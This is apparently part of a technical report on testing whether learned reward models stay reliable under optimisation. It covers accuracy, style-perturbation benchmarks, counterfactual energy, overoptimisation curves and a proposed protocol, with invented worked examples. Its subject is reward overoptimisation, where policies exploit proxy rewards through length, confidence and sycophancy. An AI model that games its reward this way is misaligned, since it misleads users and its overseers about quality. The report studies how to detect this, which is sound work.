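Lamparth and colleagues recommend running such a test with at least two reference policies from different model families and reporting length, confidence and sycophancy along with correctness. Comparing the trained policies at several values of KL and at the same β would help separate the effects of removing a feature and rescaling the reward. Even if the test found no problems, it would cover only the features on the list. Readers who compare the answers without knowing which policy produced them could look for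 patterns that the list omits.

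## Measuring how robust a learned objective is

Developers usually have to choose a reward model before they see the resulting policy, so they need tests that predict how the reward model will behave under optimisation. These tests differ in what they hold fixed. Accuracy tests use a fixed set of labelled responses. Controlled-change tests keep the content of a response fixed and alter its style or wording. Optimisation tests fix only the prompts and the reference policy, so the responses change as optimisation gets stronger.

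### Accuracy on held-out pairs

Pairwise accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons in which the reward model gives the preferred response the higher score. It is easy to compute and identifies reward models that have learned little. But it does not measure the size of errors and counts every pair equally, so one badly misjudged response hardly affects it, even if that response has the highest score.

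In an invented example, a prompt has 40 equally likely responses, ranked from 1 (worst) to 40 (best). The reward model orders 39 of them perfectly but gives its highest score to the worst one. Of the 780 possible pairs, it misorders only the 39 that include this response, so its pairwise accuracy is 95%.

| Samples in best-of-n | Chance of returning the worst response | Average true rank |
|---|---|---|
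| 1 | 2.5% | 20.5 |
| 4 | 9.6% | 29.6 |
| 16 | 33% | 25.8 |
| 64 | 80% | 8.7 |

With 1,000 responses, the same flaw would leave accuracy at 99.8% and would only delay the failure to larger n.

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "error-regret mismatch" for cases where a reward model has low test error but the policy trained on it has high regret. Regret is how far the policy's true reward falls short of the best achievable. The paper proves that a sufficiently low expected test error guarantees low regret, but that for any fixed test error, some realistic data distributions still allow a mismatch.

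Suppose the reward model's average absolute error on the test distribution is ε, and the rarest response has probability p. The error on any single response is then at most ε/p, so a policy that maximises the proxy loses at most 2ε/p in true reward compared with the best policy. This loss is small when ε is much smaller than p. For a fixed ε, however, the error on a rare enough response can be arbitrarily large. An average error of 0.01 allows an error of 10 points on a response with a probability of one in 1,000, and most responses of a language model are far rarer than that. Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems persist under the kinds of policy regularisation used in RLHF. These are worst-case results, so they show that low average error doesn't guarantee a good policy, but not how often a reward model with low error produces a bad one.

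Accuracy also depends on which pairs the developer holds out. Hong and colleagues distinguish four cases, by whether the prompts are new and whether the models that wrote the responses are new. Pairs in which both are new give the most relevant test, because an optimised policy is in effect a new model writing the responses.

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, examined how reward models judge the preferences of people they have not seen. They used two datasets of human preferences, PRISM (unrelated to the training method of the same name) and Community. On each, they trained a reward model with 1 billion parameters 25 times on different subsets of users, so that each pair appeared in 20 training sets and was absent from 5. For every pair they computed

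memorisation = (probability of ranking it correctly when trained on it) − (the same probability when it is held out).

Most pairs had high probabilities in both conditions. The pairs that the reward models had to memorise tended to be ones where users had preferred a brief answer, sometimes a single word, over a longer one, or a refusal over a compliant answer. On unseen pairs, the reward models relied more on length and compliance.

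The responses in PRISM came from 21 language models, and which model wrote a response was among the strongest predictors of memorisation. A reward model can therefore score well on held-out pairs from the same 21 models partly by recognising their styles. Verhoeven and colleagues recommend holding out whole groups of users or response models. Their own unseen pairs were only mildly novel, because they came from new users within the same datasets. They also held out each pair only five times, and their analysis is correlational.

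### Changing style while keeping the content

RM-Bench, a 2024 benchmark, tests whether a reward model can tell substance from style. It presents correct and incorrect answers from GPT-4o in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with markdown formatting (described in Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*). This gives nine comparisons between a correct answer and an incorrect one. The styles match in three, the correct answer is more elaborate in three, and it is plainer in the other three.

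The average over all nine can hide a bias. Suppose one reward model is right 70% of the time in each group, while another is right 98% of the time when the correct answer is more elaborate, 75% when the styles match and 37% when the correct answer is plainer. Both average 70%, but only the second is strongly biased towards elaborate answers. Comparing the groups reveals this bias, but not a bias towards confidence or flattery, because the three styles do not vary those features.

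reWordBench, from 2025, rewrites benchmark items without changing their meaning and checks whether the reward model still ranks them correctly. Pathmanathan and Huang tested REFORM in a similar way. A 70-billion-parameter language model added the verbosity, capitalisation, repetition and misspelling, and they measured the percentage drop in the share of pairs ranked correctly. Such tests detect sensitivity to the chosen rewrites, but a reward model that gave every response the same score would also be perfectly insensitive. A small drop is therefore meaningful only alongside good accuracy on the original pairs. The rewriter can also change the quality of a response by accident.

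Counterfactual energy measures the size of a reward model's response to style. Moya and colleagues introduced it to estimate which ties would be most useful for training, but it also works as a test. It needs a probe, a set of N tied pairs that the developer keeps out of training. If m_i is the difference between the two rewards in pair i, then

E = (1/N) · (m_1² + … + m_N²).

The two responses in each pair are equally good, so any difference in reward (the margin) comes from spurious features. Squaring the margins prevents opposite errors from cancelling. For example, margins of +2 and −2 average to zero but have an energy of 4.

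In the earlier example with biased labellers, the reward gave style a weight of 0.40. On a probe with an average squared style difference of 9, the reward's energy is 0.40² × 9 = 1.44, or a typical error of 1.2 points. Adding one such tie for every three comparisons reduced the weight to 0.08, the energy to 0.06 and the typical error to 0.24 points.

Skew would depend only on which response in each pair scored higher. The size of the margin also matters, because a margin of a few hundredths of a point can make a habit nearly universal when β is small. Developers should therefore compare √E with the β they plan to use. To compare reward models with different scales, they can divide E by the average squared margin on ordinary comparisons.

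Like tie training, the test misses features that do not vary within the pairs and is affected by the judge's mistakes about which responses are tied. A probe made by editing has fewer such mistakes, but it covers only the features the developer thought to edit.

*RewardBench 2*, released in 2025, includes a test based on natural ties. According to Viswanathan and colleagues, each prompt in its "Ties" section has one or more acceptable answers and at least three unacceptable ones. One part of the score checks whether every acceptable answer outscores every unacceptable one, and the other checks whether the gap between the two groups exceeds the spread among the acceptable answers. Skywork V1's scores for the Wimbledon winners would fail both checks.

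### Following true reward under optimisation

None of these tests uses responses from an optimised policy. Lamparth and colleagues' theorem implies that even knowing the true reward perfectly on a fixed audit distribution is not generally enough to show that a correction has worked. A developer can instead optimise a policy against the proxy reward and track both the proxy and the true reward.

The gap between the two gains is the simplest measure, but it requires a common scale. *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning models, estimates one from the start of training:

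regret gap = (proxy gain) − α · (true gain).

Here α is the slope of the proxy against the true reward over the first tenth of the run, when the two are assumed to move together. The gap stays at zero while they keep this ratio and grows when the proxy rises faster than the ratio predicts. It grows whether the true reward levels off or falls, so it does not identify overoptimisation in the strict sense. An exploit present from the start becomes part of α and can go unnoticed.

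*Better Call Reward* also tracks the correlation between proxy and true reward over a moving window of training. This is useful because, by the covariance identity, weakening the KL penalty further raises true reward only if the two rewards covary positively among the current policy's responses to each prompt. A correlation pooled across prompts can be misleading. If easy prompts score high on both rewards, the pooled correlation can be positive even when, within each prompt, responses with higher proxy reward have lower true reward.

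Averages can also conceal errors among the highest-scoring responses, which influence optimisation most. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) therefore compares the distributions of proxy and gold scores, after putting them on a standard scale. It uses the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of distance between distributions that reflects their shapes as well as their averages. This comparison can miss differences in how the two models rank responses. If the proxy scores two responses 0 and 1 and the gold model scores them 1 and 0, the distributions are identical although the rankings are opposite.

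The KL divergence at which true reward peaks measures how much optimisation the learned reward can support. The gain in true reward at the peak also matters, because true reward can peak late even when optimisation barely improves it. A run that ends while true reward is still rising gives only a lower bound on the KL divergence at the peak.

Such curves take relatively little compute to obtain with best-of-n, because one batch of samples can be reused for every smaller n. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), which introduced the benchmark Preference Proxy Evaluations, draws up to 32 responses per prompt and checks the correctness of the one the reward model scores highest. It compares the resulting curve with that of a perfect selector. On the coding benchmark MBPP Plus, many reward models showed overoptimisation even within 32 samples.

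Kim and colleagues reduce such curves to one number. They fit Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula to the gold reward, which gives a curve f, and to the proxy, which gives a curve g. Their degree of overoptimisation is

γ = ∫₀ᵏ |f(d) − g(d)| dd / ∫₀ᵏ f(d) dd,

where d is the square root of the KL divergence and k is the end of the measured range. A value of zero means that the curves coincide.

Suppose true reward is f(d) = d − 0.25d², as in the earlier example, and proxy reward is g(d) = d. Then γ is 0.20 when measured up to d = 1 and 0.68 when measured up to n = 1,024, where d is about 2.44. True reward peaks at d = 2, so γ is positive well before any decline. Because γ describes only the overall disagreement between the two curves, a developer who wants to know where to stop optimising still needs the curves. The two rewards must also be on comparable scales, since doubling the proxy's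 scores would raise γ at n = 1,024 from 0.68 to 2.37 without changing which responses best-of-n selects.

### How well benchmark scores predict the trained policy

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's ordinary accuracy and the quality of the policy trained on it, and reward models with similar accuracy produced policies of different quality. It recommends using a fixed labelling budget for more responses per prompt instead of more prompts. *Establishing Reliability Metrics for Reward Models in Large Language Models* (2025) also concludes that accuracy benchmarks need not reflect reliability, and bases its own metric on best-of-n curves.

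Kim and colleagues tested which benchmark designs better predict γ. They measured γ for 14 open reward models on 500 mathematics problems, using the correctness of the final answer as the true reward. They then built 16 benchmarks from the same problems and calculated how much of the variation in γ each one explained (r²). The table gives results for two policies, one specialised in mathematics and one general.

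| Correct answers | Incorrect answers | Scoring | r², specialised policy | r², general policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | From unaligned GPT-4 | One pair | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Three styles of one answer | Three styles of one answer | Average of nine pairs | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Three from various models | Three from various models | Average of nine pairs | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Three from various models | Three from various models | All correct answers must win | 0.94 | 0.84 |

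The first row follows the design of RewardBench's mathematics section. Its human solutions averaged 219 tokens, while a model's step-by-step solutions averaged 407, so a reward model could often separate the answers by length. The second row follows RM-Bench. Changing the style of one answer isolates a bias well, but it produces much less variety than a policy does.

γ itself predicted performance after PPO with an r² above 0.7. It also predicted best-of-64 results closely, although part of that agreement is built in when both measurements use best-of-n on the same problems. The results on a separate set of Chinese examination problems and after PPO are therefore better evidence. Measuring γ for a single reward model took more than 500,000 evaluations, which is why a cheap benchmark that tracks it would be useful.

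The benchmarks that tracked γ best were not the best predictors of PPO results. One design had an r² above 0.83 with PPO performance, while another that tracked γ more closely had an r² of 0.74. Kim and colleagues relate this to Goodhart's law and advise against designing benchmarks solely to match γ. The difference could be due to chance, since with 14 reward models the 95% interval for an r² of 0.83 runs from roughly 0.5 to 0.95.

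They also tried the more varied design outside mathematics, with nine reward models and best-of-16. It predicted coding results better than RewardBench and RM-Bench did. For safety, its r² was not significant, though its rank correlation with the results exceeded 0.6. RM-Bench scores had a strong negative correlation with the safety results, so choosing the reward model with the best RM-Bench score would have been counterproductive. Kim and colleagues caution that the safety results were unstable because a language model judged them.

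Correctness is an unusually clear target, and LMArena's *Preference Proxy Evaluations* also tested its benchmark against human preferences. It sampled 16 responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for each of 8,000 prompts, used nine reward models to choose preferred and rejected responses, and trained a separate policy with DPO on each model's choices. People then compared the policies on Chatbot Arena, casting 12,190 votes. Each policy received about 2,700 votes, enough to measure its win rate to within about 2 percentage points. But nine policies give limited evidence about how well a benchmark predicts results, and one round of DPO on fixed responses does not test what happens when PPO keeps optimising against the reward. The design also counts voters' taste for style as true preference.

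*RewardBench 2* uses harder prompts than its predecessor, and existing reward models score about 20 points lower on it. Verhoeven and colleagues note that scores fell markedly when the benchmark excluded prompts similar to those in training data, which may explain part of the drop. The paper also reports a stronger correlation with downstream performance.

### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

Razin and colleagues showed in 2025 that even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy poorly if its scores hardly vary across the policy's responses. This is because, by the formula for π_β, the average proxy reward initially rises at a rate equal to the reward's variance under the reference policy, so a reward with little variance barely changes the policy.

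Suppose three equally likely responses have true rewards 0, 1 and 2. One reward model scores them 0, 0.1 and 0.2, which ranks every pair correctly. Another scores them 0, 2 and 1, which gets one of the three pairs wrong. At β = 1, the accurate model raises the average true reward by 0.07 and the flawed one raises it by 0.15. At β = 0.1, the accurate model raises it by 0.58, but the flawed one raises it by almost nothing because the policy nearly always gives the response with true reward 1, which equals the original average.

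In this example, lowering β fixes the problem. It is harder to fix when the variance differs across prompts, because a single β then allows too little change where the variance is low and too much where it is high. Standard GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group, which evens out the scale but also magnifies meaningless differences between equally good answers. Best-of-n is unaffected by the scale, so a benchmark that checks only rankings can predict best-of-n results well but reinforcement learning results poorly. Because the variance depends on the policy's responses, the same reward model may train one policy well and another slowly.

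### A protocol

The following protocol is this report's own proposal, built from these measures. It starts from K₀, the KL divergence the developer expects the final policy to reach. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning need separate values of K₀ because, as Gao and colleagues found, the same KL corresponds to different amounts of optimisation in the two methods.

1. **Choose the prompts and policies.** Take 800 prompts that are absent from the reward model's training data, and two reference policies from different model families, as Lamparth and colleagues recommend.
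2. **Test the reward before optimisation.** Sample 16 responses per prompt from each reference policy. Record pairwise accuracy, the standard deviation of the proxy and its correlation with the true reward, all within prompts. Measure counterfactual energy on a separate probe of edited ties.
3. **Optimise past the intended point.** Use both best-of-n and the planned reinforcement learning algorithm, and keep the policies at K₀/2, K₀, 2K₀ and 3K₀. For best-of-n with K₀ = 2 nats, these levels correspond to n of about 6, 19, 147 and 1,100.
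4. **Measure each policy on its own new responses.** Record the KL divergence, the proxy and true gains in standard deviations under the reference policy, the rate of factual errors, and the change in length, stated confidence and sycophancy. Read the highest-scoring responses separately.

A program can supply the true reward when it can check the answers. Otherwise, people should rate the responses without knowing which policy produced them, and they should have enough time and access to sources to check the claims. Rating only the reference policies and the policies at K₀ and 2K₀ takes 8,000 ratings. A gold model from an unrelated family can score the responses at the other levels if it agrees with the human ratings where both exist.

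The developer should set the pass mark before the runs. A reasonable one has three conditions, which must hold for both reference policies and both methods:

- True reward at K₀ is above the reference policy's by more than two standard errors.
- True reward at 2K₀ is no more than 0.1 standard deviations below its value at K₀.
- Factual errors have not increased at K₀, and no tracked feature has grown beyond a preset limit unless the raters judge the growth useful.

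If individual responses have a standard deviation of about 1, the difference between two policies' averages over 800 prompts has a standard error of about 0.05, so a fall of 0.1 is just large enough to detect. If true reward is equal at K₀ and 2K₀, Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula puts the peak at about 1.46 times K₀, which leaves some margin for error.

The table applies the second condition to invented results for two reward models with the same proxy gains and K₀ = 2 nats.

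| KL (nats) | Proxy gain, both | True gain, model X | True gain, model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 1.70 | 1.11 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 2.40 | 1.40 | 0.52 |
| 6 | 2.94 | 1.55 | 0.17 |

Both policies are much better than the reference policy at 2 nats. Model Y fails because its true gain drops by 0.20 between 2 and 4 nats, so a run that moved slightly further from the reference policy than planned would lose quality. Model X meets this condition, but it would still have failed the test if its policy's factual error rate had risen from 9% to 15% at 2 nats.

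Detecting rare failures requires a larger sample, because even if none of 800 responses contains a severe failure, the true rate could still be about 0.4%. A developer who uses the protocol to choose among many reward models should retest the winner on new prompts, because its first result will partly reflect luck.
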